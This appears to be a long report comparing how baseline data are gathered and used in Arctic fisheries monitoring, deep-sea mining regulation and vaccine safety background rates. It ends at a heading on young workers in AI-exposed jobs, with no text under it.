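Monitoring the gateways can detect fish arriving from the south, but not fish that already live under the ice, such as polar cod. It also leaves out the long Siberian coast between the two gateways. The experts added the remaining coastal waters as a fourth area to monitor but did not score them. None of the 38 entries in their inventory of existing programmes is listed under Russia.

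Some of the proxies are also ambiguous. Fishing vessels broadcast their positions, but a fleet that works further north each year may be following fish, or it may be responding to thinner ice, a new quota or cheaper fuel. The experts concluded that scientists should infer the state of the fish stocks only from several indicators together.

### What ships have found under the ice

Norwegian scientists have since done some of the direct sampling that was missing in 2017. *Under-ice observations by trawls and multi-frequency acoustics in the Central Arctic Ocean* (Ingvaldsen, Eriksen and colleagues, 2023) describes 12 trawl hauls from the icebreaker *Kronprins Haakon* in August and September 2021. The team worked at six locations between Svalbard and 87.5° north, on the Atlantic side. They used a trawl for open-water fish in eight hauls and a finer net for large plankton in the other four, mostly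 at depths between 50 and 550 metres. They also recorded echoes at six sound frequencies.

The 12 hauls caught seven fish: five glacier lanternfish, one polar cod and one Greenland halibut larva. The polar cod was the longest, at 8 centimetres. Crustaceans and jellyfish-like animals made up most of the catch. The echosounder showed layers of animals at every location, but their echoes were much weaker than in the Norwegian and Barents seas. As far as the team knows, nobody had caught lanternfish or Greenland halibut so far north before. The catch fits with southern species moving in, but it may only mean that nobody had trawled there.

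Based on their coordinates, the two southernmost locations are within 200 nautical miles of Svalbard, in waters where Norway manages fishing, so they are outside the treaty area. Five of the seven fish were caught at those locations. Eight hauls at four locations inside the treaty area caught the other two, both lanternfish.

This is weak evidence that the area is empty. The two hauls at each location were too close together to count separately, so the team had only four independent trials for fish longer than 8 centimetres. If *p* is the share of places where the nets would catch such a fish, solving (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 53%, even if the team had chosen its locations at random.

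The echoes make a large stock near the ship's route less likely, since a dense shoal would have shown up on the echosounder. But they also suggest that the nets missed some fish. At the southernmost location, echoes from 300 to 500 metres down matched fish about 7 centimetres long, longer than anything the trawl caught at that depth. Earlier expeditions also found individual Atlantic cod and ice cod in the same basin, so some larger fish live there.

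The hauls covered one late summer and did not reach the seabed. They were also far from the shallower waters near the Pacific gateway, where the experts in Ottawa had expected more life. The Russian official Sokolov described Arctic cod as denser towards the ice, probably meaning the species Europeans call polar cod. A single specimen does little to support him, but he may have meant the Siberian side, where the *Kronprins Haakon* did not go.

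The same ship collected echoes over longer distances in 2022, when it reached the North Pole, and in 2023. Misund, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Area Back Scatter of Marine Organisms in the Arctic Ocean*, found substantial numbers of capelin, cod and redfish on the shelf around Svalbard. From the edge of the shelf to the pole, they found only a weak mid-water layer. Their software normally gives echo strength in whole numbers, but the central Arctic echoes were so faint that the researchers had it changed to show three decimal places.

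Icebreaking made so much noise that the team had to delete many stretches of the recordings. The remaining recordings came mostly from times when the ship was moving through open channels in the ice, where fish may be more or less common than under solid ice.

Scientists also had to decide which animals produced each echo. Software suggested categories, but the scientists made the final allocation by hand. Misund and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly subjective, and they cite an experiment in which seven teams interpreted the same recordings from the Barents Sea. The teams largely agreed on how much of the echo came from living things, but differed considerably over how to divide it between fish and plankton. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because if a different team interprets the echoes in 2030 and reports more fish than in 2022, the number of fish may not have changed.

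### Why there are no triggers

In the experts' plan, crossing a trigger would lead only to a new mapping survey, not to opening or closing a fishery. Even so, the experts did not set any trigger values.

One reason was that they did not know how much the indicators vary naturally. On the shelf west and north of Svalbard, the fish echo recorded on the Norwegian cruise's way home in 2023 was more than ten times as strong as in 2022, because young capelin, cod and other fish were abundant. A trigger set at a doubling would have prompted a repeat survey, at a cost of millions of dollars, after one good breeding season.

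The experts thought scientists would need more than five years of data to allow for such swings, which is longer than the whole mapping phase. Statistics support their view. If an indicator's yearly values follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their true spread after three annual readings runs from about half to six times the observed spread. Six readings narrow that to between 0.6 and 2.5 times.

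Relying on single indicators would also produce false alarms. Suppose each of the ten indicators crosses its trigger by chance in 2.3% of years. If they vary independently, the chance of at least one crossing in a given year is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or 21%, which is about one false alarm every five years. If scientists act only when at least two indicators cross in the same year, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2%. The real chance would be higher, because one warm year can shift temperature, ice and plankton together. Scientists need to know how the indicators move together to choose a sensible rule.

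Leaving the triggers unset was therefore reasonable in 2018, when the experts expected a working group to choose the values later. But the science group's work plan for 2025 and 2026 lists 12 tasks, and setting triggers is not one of them (CAO Fisheries Agreement COP, *Report, Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties*, 2025). Until somebody sets them, scientists could watch cod spread north for years without an agreed value at which to survey again.

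### Rules for sharing the data

Article 4 of the treaty required the parties to establish a Joint Program of Scientific Research and Monitoring by June 2023, two years after the treaty entered into force. By the same deadline, they had to adopt a data-sharing protocol as part of the program. The protocol is a set of agreed rules on what data the parties collect, in what form, who receives the data and when, and what stays confidential.

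The Meeting of Scientific Experts on Fish Stocks in the Central Arctic Ocean had wanted the protocol in operation before mapping began, and had already drafted a data policy. They based it on the policy of the Distributed Biological Observatory, an existing international scheme for sharing Arctic data. Under the draft, a team returning from a cruise would go through these steps:

1. Within about a month of finishing its sampling, the team files metadata on a common website. These describe what it measured, where, when and with which instruments, and whom to contact. They follow ISO 19115, an international standard for describing geographic data.
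2. The team checks its data and deposits them in a national or institutional archive. The data include ocean conditions, sea ice, the abundance of species from algae to marine mammals, and measurements of individual animals.
3. Other researchers in the programme get access first, possibly through a shared archive behind a password.
4. After the initial analyses, the archives publish the final data on the internet.
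5. Anyone who uses the data in a publication credits the scientist responsible. If they use the data extensively and that scientist's work contributed to the study, they should offer co-authorship.

The one-month deadline applies only to the metadata. The data themselves are due "as soon as possible" after collection and checking, so a team could hold them for years without clearly breaking a rule. The draft also does not override national policies on public access, so a government with restrictive rules could keep its data from the public. The experts recognised that the parties would need to agree on limits to public sharing, but apart from the password, they left most of this to later negotiation.

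The experts preferred a distributed database, in which each country stores its own records and a small central site lets users search the metadata. This gives data owners more control, which probably makes governments more willing to take part. But users then depend on all the national archives staying open and compatible. Some of the existing programmes the experts listed had their data freely available online, while others provided data only on request or in published reports.

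The parties now have a Data Management and Sharing Protocol, but in 2025 much of what they needed to apply it was unfinished. According to the CAO Fisheries Agreement COP, the protocol's requirements include core metadata standards, and the science group intends all data and reports used in the joint programme to be peer-reviewed and published. The group had not yet set up a data management team and was still writing operating procedures. Scientists who discussed a draft in March 2025 asked for a licensing system and for security standards that covered confidential data.

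The group was also still choosing a standard for each type of measurement, and metadata standards for older data from several countries. Some parties already had data to contribute but could not add it to the programme's database until there was a formal data management plan. The group calls this database "centralized", so the parties may have moved away from the distributed design of 2018.

The parties also want a website with a public section and a restricted section for meeting participants. A working group proposed rules on which documents belong in each section, how people get access to the restricted one and who makes decisions about the site. The parties discussed the proposal in June 2025 and asked for another draft. Some had not been represented in the working group, and one questioned whether the site would have a stable budget and whether it was a feasible way to share scientific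 data. The data specialists had put off deciding what to publish on the site until the working group finished.

Indigenous knowledge is harder to fit into such a system. The experts in Ottawa expected it to provide baseline information about the waters next to the high seas, but little about the high seas themselves, which are far from any community. Representatives of the Inuit Circumpolar Council could not attend, so the plan covers Indigenous knowledge only briefly. In March 2025 the council told the treaty's science group how Inuit and scientists had worked together on bowhead whales, ringed seals and winter net sampling for fish.

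The science group has not yet decided how to include this knowledge in its database. It plans to write guidelines on how to consult the people who hold it, how to acquire it and who owns it. Ownership is probably the hardest of these. Scientists can publish temperature readings without harming anyone, but a community may not want outsiders to know where it hunts.

### Ships, money and unfinished methods

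The experts' cost estimates help explain why so little direct sampling has taken place. For the high seas, they proposed using MOSAiC, a German expedition in which an icebreaker would drift with the ice for a year, and adding a trawl survey from one of its supply ships. The fish research would have cost about $1.84 million. The trawl survey would have lasted 20 days, including 15 days of travel and only three on fish research.

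For the high seas next to the Pacific gateway, the experts assumed that the parties would have to pay for a ship themselves. They estimated that a 50-day survey of ice-free waters would cost $2.86 million and a 60-day survey of ice-covered waters would cost $7.05 million, including $4.5 million for the ship. The MOSAiC figure is not comparable because it includes places on board but not the full cost of running the ships.

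A crew that collected every type of data on the experts' list could probably sample only two or three stations a day in ice-free water, or 50 to 90 stations over 25 to 30 working days. Processing the results of each survey would take up to 25 people and cost about $250,000. The experts gave no overall estimate for monitoring, which would go on indefinitely.

By 2025 the joint programme was short of people as well as money. The science group had planned four documents on standard methods so that all crews would sample the same way, but in March 2025 it reported that it had finished none of them. Only one writing team had found a leader, and none of the teams had met. Nobody had volunteered in the previous year to co-chair the working group on mapping and monitoring. The science group decided to finish the documents on trawling and echosounding first, by July.

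The lack of standard methods weakens the data that countries are already collecting. The parties still send their own expeditions to the Arctic, and several have described their results to the science group. *q* cancels out only if crews fish in the same way, so scientists cannot reliably combine catch data from ships that use different nets. China presented its findings from the Chukchi Sea region and noted that the central Arctic still had no systematic or quantitative surveys of fish.

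At the parties' meeting in June 2025, the science group's chair, John Bengtson of the United States, asked them to contribute more people, ships and other resources. He warned that the programme, including its scientific advice, depended heavily on their contributions. The parties praised the group's progress, encouraged one another to contribute and named new co-chairs for its working groups. The CAO Fisheries Agreement COP recorded offers to host meetings but no specific commitment of ship time or money.

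A government content to leave the ocean closed has little reason to pay for research, since a lack of data only prolongs the closure. But if one of the parties lets the treaty lapse in 2037, fleets could arrive before anyone has a usable baseline. The experts wanted more than five years of data before anyone set a trigger, so regular fish surveys would have to begin by about 2030 to provide enough data by 2037.

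## Deep-sea mining: baselines collected by the companies that want to mine

The Arctic fisheries treaty relies on governments to pay for surveys, and they have paid for few. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining on the seabed beyond national waters, makes prospective miners pay instead. They must spend years measuring the seabed and its animals before they can apply to mine. This has produced a lot of data, but most of the evidence the ISA will use to judge an application comes from the applicant.

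Most of these companies want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt that lie on the mud several kilometres down. Innovation News Network's *New study reveals the impact of deep sea mining on marine ecosystems* reports that the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, holds more than 21 billion tonnes of them. Nobody has mined there commercially. The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001, and 17 of them cover 1.23 million square kilometres of the zone, as Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. No company has yet applied to the Authority for permission to mine.

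### From exploration to mining

The International Seabed Authority's *Recommendations for the guidance of contractors* (2023) sets out most of the sequence:

1. An applicant submits a plan of work for exploration, with a programme of baseline studies and a preliminary assessment of the effects. If the Authority approves the plan, it becomes an exploration contract, normally for 15 years.
2. Before exploring, the contractor submits an impact assessment of its planned activities, a monitoring programme and data that could contribute to a baseline.
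3. The contractor carries out the baseline studies. It can map the seabed, take pictures and collect small samples without a further impact assessment.
4. If it wants to test mining equipment, it submits an environmental impact statement at least a year ahead. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, reviews the statement. The contractor then monitors the site before, during and after the test.
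5. The contractor applies for an exploitation contract, which would allow commercial mining. Its impact assessment draws mainly on the baseline and the test results.

Test mining is the seabed equivalent of exploratory fishing. The Authority already has rules for test mining, whereas the Arctic parties still have none for exploratory fishing. But the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining.

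The guidance may not be legally binding. The regulations oblige contractors to establish baselines "taking into account" the Commission's recommendations. Bräger and colleagues (2020), in *The current status of environmental requirements for deep seabed mining*, conclude that this makes the recommendations binding, but that seems too strong, because a contractor can take advice into account and still depart from it. The guidance also allows a contractor to request an exemption by arguing that a requirement is not feasible at its site.

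### What contractors measure, and for how long

The baseline covers water movement, water chemistry, seabed geology, living communities, the mixing of sediment by burrowing animals, and the material that sinks from above. Contractors need the physical measurements partly to predict plumes, the clouds of mud that form when a collector disturbs the seabed or a ship pumps waste water back into the sea.

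Contractors use different methods to sample organisms of different sizes. They photograph animals larger than about 2 centimetres along fixed lines and leave a time-lapse camera on the seabed for at least a year. For smaller animals, they lower a box corer, which cuts out a quarter of a square metre of mud, and wash the mud through a sieve with 0.3-millimetre holes. They identify microbes from DNA. They also use sediment traps to collect sinking material month by month.

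The guidance sets no fixed length for the whole baseline, but studies should last long enough to show how conditions vary between seasons and years. One or more test sites and the control area should "ideally" be sampled at least once a year for three years. As with the Arctic indicators, three annual readings are too few to show how much conditions normally vary.

The contractor also proposes its own triggers. Its test plan should specify the events that could lead it to suspend or change the work because of serious harm. The Commission can ask for more information or decline to recommend the plan. However, the Authority's guidance sets no standard value, such as a percentage loss of animals, at which every contractor must stop.

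The Commission has limited time to check all this. Its session of 29 June to 10 July 2026 covered 30 annual reports from contractors along with its other business, according to Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority's Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight* (2026).

### Affected and control zones

For test mining, the Authority asks the contractor to mark out two zones. The impact reference zone is where the machine will work. The preservation reference zone is a similar place that the machine and its plumes will not reach. The two zones are the affected and control sites in a before-after-control-impact comparison.

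The control zone must be far enough away that drifting plumes don't reach it, but close enough to resemble the mined seabed. These requirements conflict because food supply and species change with distance. The guidance asks contractors to look for disturbance more than 10 kilometres from the test and to choose a control zone with comparable species.

A poorly matched control zone can exaggerate the effect of mining or hide it. Suppose both zones start with 100 animals per square metre. A natural food shortage removes 30 from the mined zone and mining removes another 20, so the count there falls by 50. If the control zone lies under more productive water and loses only 10, the estimated loss from mining is 40, twice the true figure. If the control zone is more sensitive to the shortage and loses 50, mining appears to have had no effect.

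The contractor's interests also affect the choice of control zone, because the contractor would lose least by preserving ground with few nodules. But many species live on the nodules, the only hard surface available, so a control zone without nodules would lack the animals most at risk from mining. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2025), in *Comments on the draft exploitation regulations*, proposed requiring applicants to show that the zones are similar before mining starts, and drawing the contract area around suitable zones if necessary. This is sensible because nobody can check the match after mining starts.

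The zones also need enough samples. *Environmental considerations for impact and preservation reference zones*, which makes 11 recommendations for designing them, points out that only a thorough baseline survey can show how likely a given design is to detect a change. For a simple comparison of two zones, statisticians use a rough rule:

samples per zone ≈ 16 × (spread between samples ÷ difference to detect)²

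This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the spread between cores is 40% of the average count, detecting a 30% loss takes about 28 cores per zone, and detecting a 15% loss takes about 114. A full before-and-after comparison needs about twice as many cores per zone, both before and after mining. The 40% is invented, and a contractor can learn the real figure only from its baseline. Without that figure, it may take too few cores and report no significant effect when there was one.

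### The DeepData database

In 2019 the Authority launched DeepData, a database of the information contractors send it. Environmental data, such as species records, water chemistry and currents, are public. Equipment designs and data on the size and quality of the mineral deposit are confidential. This makes sense commercially, but the confidential data include the density of nodules, which is also a feature of the habitat. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether a control zone has as many nodules as the mined one.

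Under the guidance, contractors file a cruise report within a year, and the environmental data should be freely available within four years of the cruise. A company could therefore apply to mine before the public can see its latest surveys. By contrast, the Arctic scientists asked in their draft for a description of the data within about a month.

Rabone, Horton and colleagues (2023) examined the biological records in *A review of the International Seabed Authority database DeepData*. They found many duplicated datasets, no unique identifiers for records and serious problems with species names. An analyst who counts a duplicated sample twice will overestimate how common a species is and how reliable the baseline is. The team also found that quality improved after 2021, when the Authority began publishing the records through OBIS, an international database of marine life. The Pew Charitable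 Trusts, which want tighter control of seabed mining, funded the review, but anyone with access to the records can check the faults it reports.

OBIS lists 177,449 of these records in 138 datasets. About 8.5% have no scientific name. None includes the uncertainty of its position, so researchers studying a mining track a few metres wide could mistake an affected sample for a control if its position is off by 20 metres.

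### Three tests on the seabed

In 1989 German researchers started a disturbance and recolonisation experiment (DISCOL) about 4,150 metres down in the Peru Basin. They sampled the seabed and then towed an eight-metre-wide plough 78 times across a circle of about 11 square kilometres, which turned over roughly a fifth of the area and buried the nodules instead of collecting them. Scientists returned several times, most recently in 2015, 26 years later. The plough marks were still visible, and animals that filter food from the water remained scarcer in the disturbed areas. Microbes in the tracks were up to four times less active than in undisturbed mud, and the researchers estimated that microbial functions would need more than 50 years to recover.

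DISCOL had a baseline and control sites, but it probably understates how long a mined area would take to recover. The plough missed most of the seabed within the circle, so animals could return from a few metres away. A commercial collector would clear large continuous areas.

In March 1979 engineers tested a 14-metre-long machine that removed nodules from the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. It left a strip about eight metres wide, according to *Deep-sea mining scars remain after 40 years, but life returning*. A British-led expedition revisited the strip in 2023. *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* (Jones, Arias and colleagues, 2025) found that the sediment was still altered after 44 years and many groups of animals were still affected. Some had begun to return, including small animals in the mud and even some large ones that live attached to the seabed. Where only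 the sediment plume had settled, some groups were as abundant as in the control areas.

This study compared a narrow strip of seabed with the seabed just outside it, rather than with the same strip before the machine arrived. That is less of a weakness than it was for Pennsylvania's water wells, because the two areas were probably very similar beforehand. A mine covering hundreds of square kilometres would have no such similar seabed beside it, so its operator would depend much more on a baseline.

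The best evidence so far comes from NORI-D, a contract area in the same zone. It belongs to Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. In October 2022, a prototype collector gathered about 3,000 tonnes of nodules there at a depth of 4,280 metres. In *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity*, Stewart, Wiklund and colleagues (2025) studied animals larger than 0.3 millimetres in the mud, using samples from the two years before the test and about two months after it.

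In the tracks, the density of animals fell by 37% and the number of species by 32%. The number of species fell partly because a smaller sample of animals usually contains fewer species. When the team corrected for this, it found no clear fall in diversity. In the area the plume reached, Ethical Markets' *Ocean mining expedition provides first direct evidence of deep-sea mining impact* reports no clear drop in density but a change in which species were dominant.

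The controls were useful, since the unmined communities also changed during the study, probably because the amount of food reaching the seabed varied (Scientific Frontline, *New deep-sea species discovered during mining test*, 2025).

The study is large by deep-sea standards, but its roughly 80 box cores together cover only about 20 square metres, which is small for the area they have to represent. After the test, the team took ten cores in the tracks, ten at two unmined control sites and only five in the plume area, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss there. The data include five cores from the official preservation reference zone, all from the first of four sampling rounds, so the zone could not serve as the control for this test. The team was still finding new species as it examined more samples, and nobody can tell whether the machine removed a rare species that no core had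 caught.

### Who should pay for the baseline

The Metals Company funded the NORI-D study, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Deep-Sea Mining Test in the Pacific Drastically Reduced Biodiversity and Animal Populations* notes. The company's subsidiary requested the work because it needed the results for its application. In this case, at least, the funding did not stop the scientists, who worked for museums, universities and a public research centre, from publishing a result that the company's critics now quote.

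The conflict of interest is more serious in decisions made before anyone analyses a sample. A contractor chooses where its zones go, how many cores it takes and which years it samples. If it records few animals beforehand, later losses will look small. If it takes too few cores, its monitoring will probably find no significant effect. It can do all this without falsifying data, so peer review of the final paper may not reveal it. Pennsylvania's gas companies did not have the same incentive, and they had less freedom because the household wells they sampled were in fixed places.

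The usual defense of letting mining companies collect the baselines is that nobody else will pay for surveys at that depth. The NORI-D project took five years and more than 160 days at sea. The Arctic planners' estimate for an icebreaker implies a rate of $75,000 a day. Ship time alone would have cost about $12 million at that rate, although an ordinary research ship is cheaper.

Companies may not mine in about 30% of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, but Adrian Glover of London's Natural History Museum, the senior author of the NORI-D study, says that scientists have virtually no idea what lives in these protected areas. Without that knowledge, nobody can say whether a species found in a mining area also survives elsewhere.

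Governments have paid for some deep-sea research, including DISCOL and several European programmes on the effects of mining, but not for routine surveys of every contract area. Even if contractors must fund these surveys, they don't have to control them. The Authority could charge each contractor a fee, choose the survey team itself and approve the zones before sampling begins. It already has the right to send inspectors aboard contractors' ships, and it encourages contractors to pool their research. A fee would cost the companies little more than they pay now and would remove much of the conflict of interest.

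### The moratorium and the unfinished code

By late 2026, 46 countries had called for a halt to deep-sea mining, according to Alberts and Alegría. These countries make up a little over a quarter of the Authority's members. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) names Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom among them. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) adds Mauritius, Mozambique and the Congo as recent supporters.

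Among the supporters, France has called for an outright ban, while most of the others want a conditional prohibition that lasts until scientists understand the effects on marine life. The United Kingdom's 2023 position requires enough evidence to assess the impact and strong, enforceable environmental rules from the Authority. The condition on rules is easy to verify, but the one on evidence is as open-ended as the Arctic treaty's test and sets no limit on how large a loss would be acceptable. After NORI-D, for instance, an advocate of mining can say that scientists have measured the effect, and an opponent can reply that two months shows nothing about recovery.

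There is no formal moratorium, but commercial mining has not started under the Authority because the Authority has not adopted its mining code, the rules for exploitation, and no company has applied to mine without it. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that the Authority's Council left benefit-sharing, liability and environmental compensation unresolved at its March 2026 meeting. The Council met again in July without finishing the code, and the full membership then ended its annual session without an agreement.

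This delay protects the seabed less securely than the missed deadline for exploratory fishing protects the Arctic. Under a 1994 agreement on the law of the sea, a member state whose company plans to mine can require the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider an application. Nauru, NORI's sponsor, used this provision in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023. Members disagree about whether the Council would have to approve an application, so until now the restriction has also depended on companies choosing not to apply.

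### The American route

The United States has never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, so it is not a member of the Authority. The US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 was meant to cover mining in international waters until the convention was ready, but remains in force. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the act, to speed up permits. His administration wants a source of metals outside China, which dominates their processing.

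In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that this area partly overlaps areas that the company's subsidiaries explore under contracts with the Authority. The company can therefore use a baseline that it collected under the Authority's rules to seek a permit from a government outside those rules.

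NOAA expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify this application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification means that NOAA accepts the company's plans and its financial and technical ability, but it is not a permit. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that an environmental impact statement and more public comment would follow before any mining. The timetable is tight. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that Erik Noble, a NOAA official, promised a first commercial permit within 12 months. He also said that monitoring data should be public.

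On 30 September 2026, conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying a separate exploration application from the same company. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) alleges that NOAA released none of the relevant material, including studies of the environmental effects, for public review. No court has ruled on the claim yet. If it is true, outsiders had less chance to check the evidence than the Authority's guidance would give them before a mining test.

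Other companies have followed. UA.News' *US Pacific seabed claims could reach 963,000 sq km* reports that American claims in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone would cover 962,634 square kilometres if NOAA approved every application there. That total includes two licences that Lockheed Martin has held since the 1980s, and is nearly 80% of the area under contract with the Authority. NOAA argues that mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. The Authority and the European Commission reject this.

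The American route weakens the restriction even before anyone mines. A company that dislikes the Authority's conditions can now threaten to leave, which gives members who want it to stay a reason to relax the mining code or rush it. The Authority opened an inquiry into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries had broken their contracts by pursuing American permits. In July 2026 it nevertheless extended NORI's exploration contract, according to a Greenpeace statement on the Czech news site Ekolist.cz. Cancelling the contract would have punished the company but also ended the Authority's direct control over it.

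The Arctic negotiators avoided this problem by bringing in the main fishing powers and waiting for all ten parties to ratify. The Authority has far more members, but they do not include the United States, which has the money, companies and legislation to act alone. Its members can still have some influence on what happens to the nodules after they leave the seabed. The Metals Company may process them in existing plants abroad, and Legal 500 warns that miners with American permits face legal risks under other countries' laws. Governments could refuse the cargo, as some have decided to do with Russian mackerel. That would make unilateral mining less profitable, but it would not protect the seabed if the United States built its own processing plants.

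## Vaccine safety and AI's effects on society: background rates

Marine scientists can leave part of the seabed unmined as a control, but a mass vaccination campaign is meant to reach almost everyone, so there may soon be few comparable unvaccinated people left. Regulators therefore compare the number of people who fall ill after vaccination with a background rate, which is how often the illness occurs without the vaccine.

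They need this comparison because some people fall ill by coincidence soon after vaccination. Israel interrupted its seasonal flu campaign in 2006 after four people died within 24 hours of vaccination. All four were at high risk of sudden death because of their age and existing illnesses. Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009) explain in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* that more than 1 in 1,000 such patients die in any week, so chance alone could have produced about 20 deaths within a day of vaccination.

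### Counting the expected cases

Regulators calculate the number of coincidental cases like this:

expected cases = background rate × people vaccinated × length of the risk window

The risk window is the period after vaccination in which the vaccine might plausibly cause the illness. Suppose an illness strikes 5 people per 100,000 each year, a health service vaccinates 10 million people, and the risk window is 42 days:

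(5 ÷ 100,000) × 10,000,000 × (42 ÷ 365) ≈ 58

About 58 people would fall ill within six weeks even if the vaccine did nothing. If doctors reported 90 cases, the regulator would have a signal, meaning an excess that needs investigating, because chance rarely moves a count of 58 by more than about 15. But if the background rate were 10 per 100,000, the expected number would be 115, and the same 90 reports would look reassuring. If the regulator wrongly assumed a rate of 2.5 per 100,000, it would expect only 29 cases, and the 58 coincidental ones would look like a doubling of the risk.

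Black and colleagues collected background rates in 2009, as governments began vaccinating against H1N1 pandemic flu. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, was a particular worry because cases had increased during a swine flu vaccination campaign in 1976–77. The team calculated that if the UK vaccinated 10 million people, about 21.5 would develop the syndrome within six weeks by coincidence. In a US campaign of 100 million, there would be 200 or more such cases. Out of every million pregnant women vaccinated, 397 would miscarry within a day by coincidence, although the team thought this figure was probably too high because women are not vaccinated evenly throughout pregnancy.

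Officials in Ontario made a similar calculation for their own H1N1 campaign. Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, also estimated how many additional cases to expect if the vaccine caused the syndrome. Officials can use this second number to tell whether a campaign is large enough to reveal a real effect.

### How much the rates vary

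Errors as large as the one in the invented example are easy to make. Among men aged 65 or older, Black and colleagues found 10.13 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and related conditions per 100,000 a year in Finnish hospital records, but 4.57 in a database of British general practices. Differences in how doctors record the diagnosis may explain some of that gap.

The largest comparison came during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. In *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest*, Li, Ostropolets and colleagues (2021) measured the rates of 15 conditions in 13 databases from eight countries, covering 127 million people between 2017 and 2019. Every centre ran the same analysis code on its own records, so no patient's data had to leave the centre. The rates still differed greatly. Among women aged 65 to 74, the yearly rate of deep vein thrombosis, a blood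 clot that usually forms in the leg, ranged from 387 per 100,000 in a British database to 1,443 in a database of Americans on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

Rates differed between databases partly because some covered only general practices and contained no hospital admissions. Medicaid patients may also be less healthy than average. But the team found no consistent pattern that explained why some databases gave higher rates than others. It recommended taking the observed and expected cases from the same database. If a database misses a third of all clots both before and after vaccination, the omission cancels out when the two are compared, which is also why fish surveys tow identical nets.

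Background rates vary even more with age. In one American database, men over 85 had heart attacks 50 times as often as men aged 18 to 34. Since vaccination campaigns often start with the oldest people, a regulator who applied the average rate for all adults would see a false excess of heart attacks in the first weeks. Regulators can avoid this error by calculating expected cases separately for each age group and sex, then adding them up.

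These adjustments reduce false alarms but still leave many. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* reports a test of the approach. Without adjustment, it missed fewer than 10% of real effects, but in some scenarios it raised a false alarm every time there was no effect. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the background rate from the date of a visit to a doctor, reduced false alarms to around 50%. Comparing observed with expected counts is therefore a good way to decide what to investigate, but poor evidence that a vaccine caused anything. In *Background incidence rates from electronic healthcare databases for vaccine safety monitoring* (December 2025), Gandhi-Banga, Serradell and colleagues, most of them employees of vaccine manufacturers, proposed best practices based on the problems of the COVID-19 campaign.

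### The clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

In late February 2021, several groups of doctors reported patients with blood clots in unusual places and too few platelets, the cells that help blood clot. All the patients had recently received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. According to *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, the cases came to light through voluntary reports to manufacturers and regulators in countries including Denmark, Norway, Germany, Austria and the UK.

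When the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) met on 18 March, about 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and the committee knew of 469 reports of clots of all kinds. This was fewer than the general population would normally have, so the committee concluded, in findings published by the Belgian medicines agency (AFMPS), that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots. The reports alone are weak support for this conclusion, because doctors do not report every clot and an incomplete count will tend to fall below the expected number.

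The committee then looked at narrower categories. Among people under 50, it expected 1.35 cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain within 14 days of vaccination, and found 12. For a disorder in which clots form in many vessels at once, it expected fewer than one case and found five. Older people showed no similar excess.

The signal for brain-vein clots would have remained even if the assumed background rate had been much too low. If the true rate were 3.7 times as high, the spread that Li and colleagues found for leg clots, the committee should have expected 5 cases. Chance would produce 12 or more only about once in 180 times. By contrast, the 90 reports in the invented example were only 1.6 times the expected number, so doubling the rate was enough to remove the signal. The evidence on brain-vein clots was somewhat weaker than this calculation implies, though, because the committee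 chose what to count after doctors had already noticed a pattern. The committee also had to use rates from before the pandemic, and COVID-19 itself causes clots.

Later studies disagreed about the size of the risk. *First dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccinations and cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* lists several estimates of the rate of brain-vein clots after vaccination. In April 2021 the EMA put it at 7.7 times the expected rate, while a study in Denmark and Norway put it at 20 times. An English study found a ratio of 2.4 using a self-controlled design, which compares the period after vaccination with other periods in the same patients' lives, so differences between people matter less. *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2* warns that doctors may also have looked harder for clots in vaccinated patients, which would inflate estimates based on case reports.

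A small country could not have determined alone whether vaccination was linked to brain-vein clots. *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* reports six cases after vaccination among 2.53 million vaccinated people in Scotland, too few to draw conclusions. EMA had enough cases only because many countries pooled their reports.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

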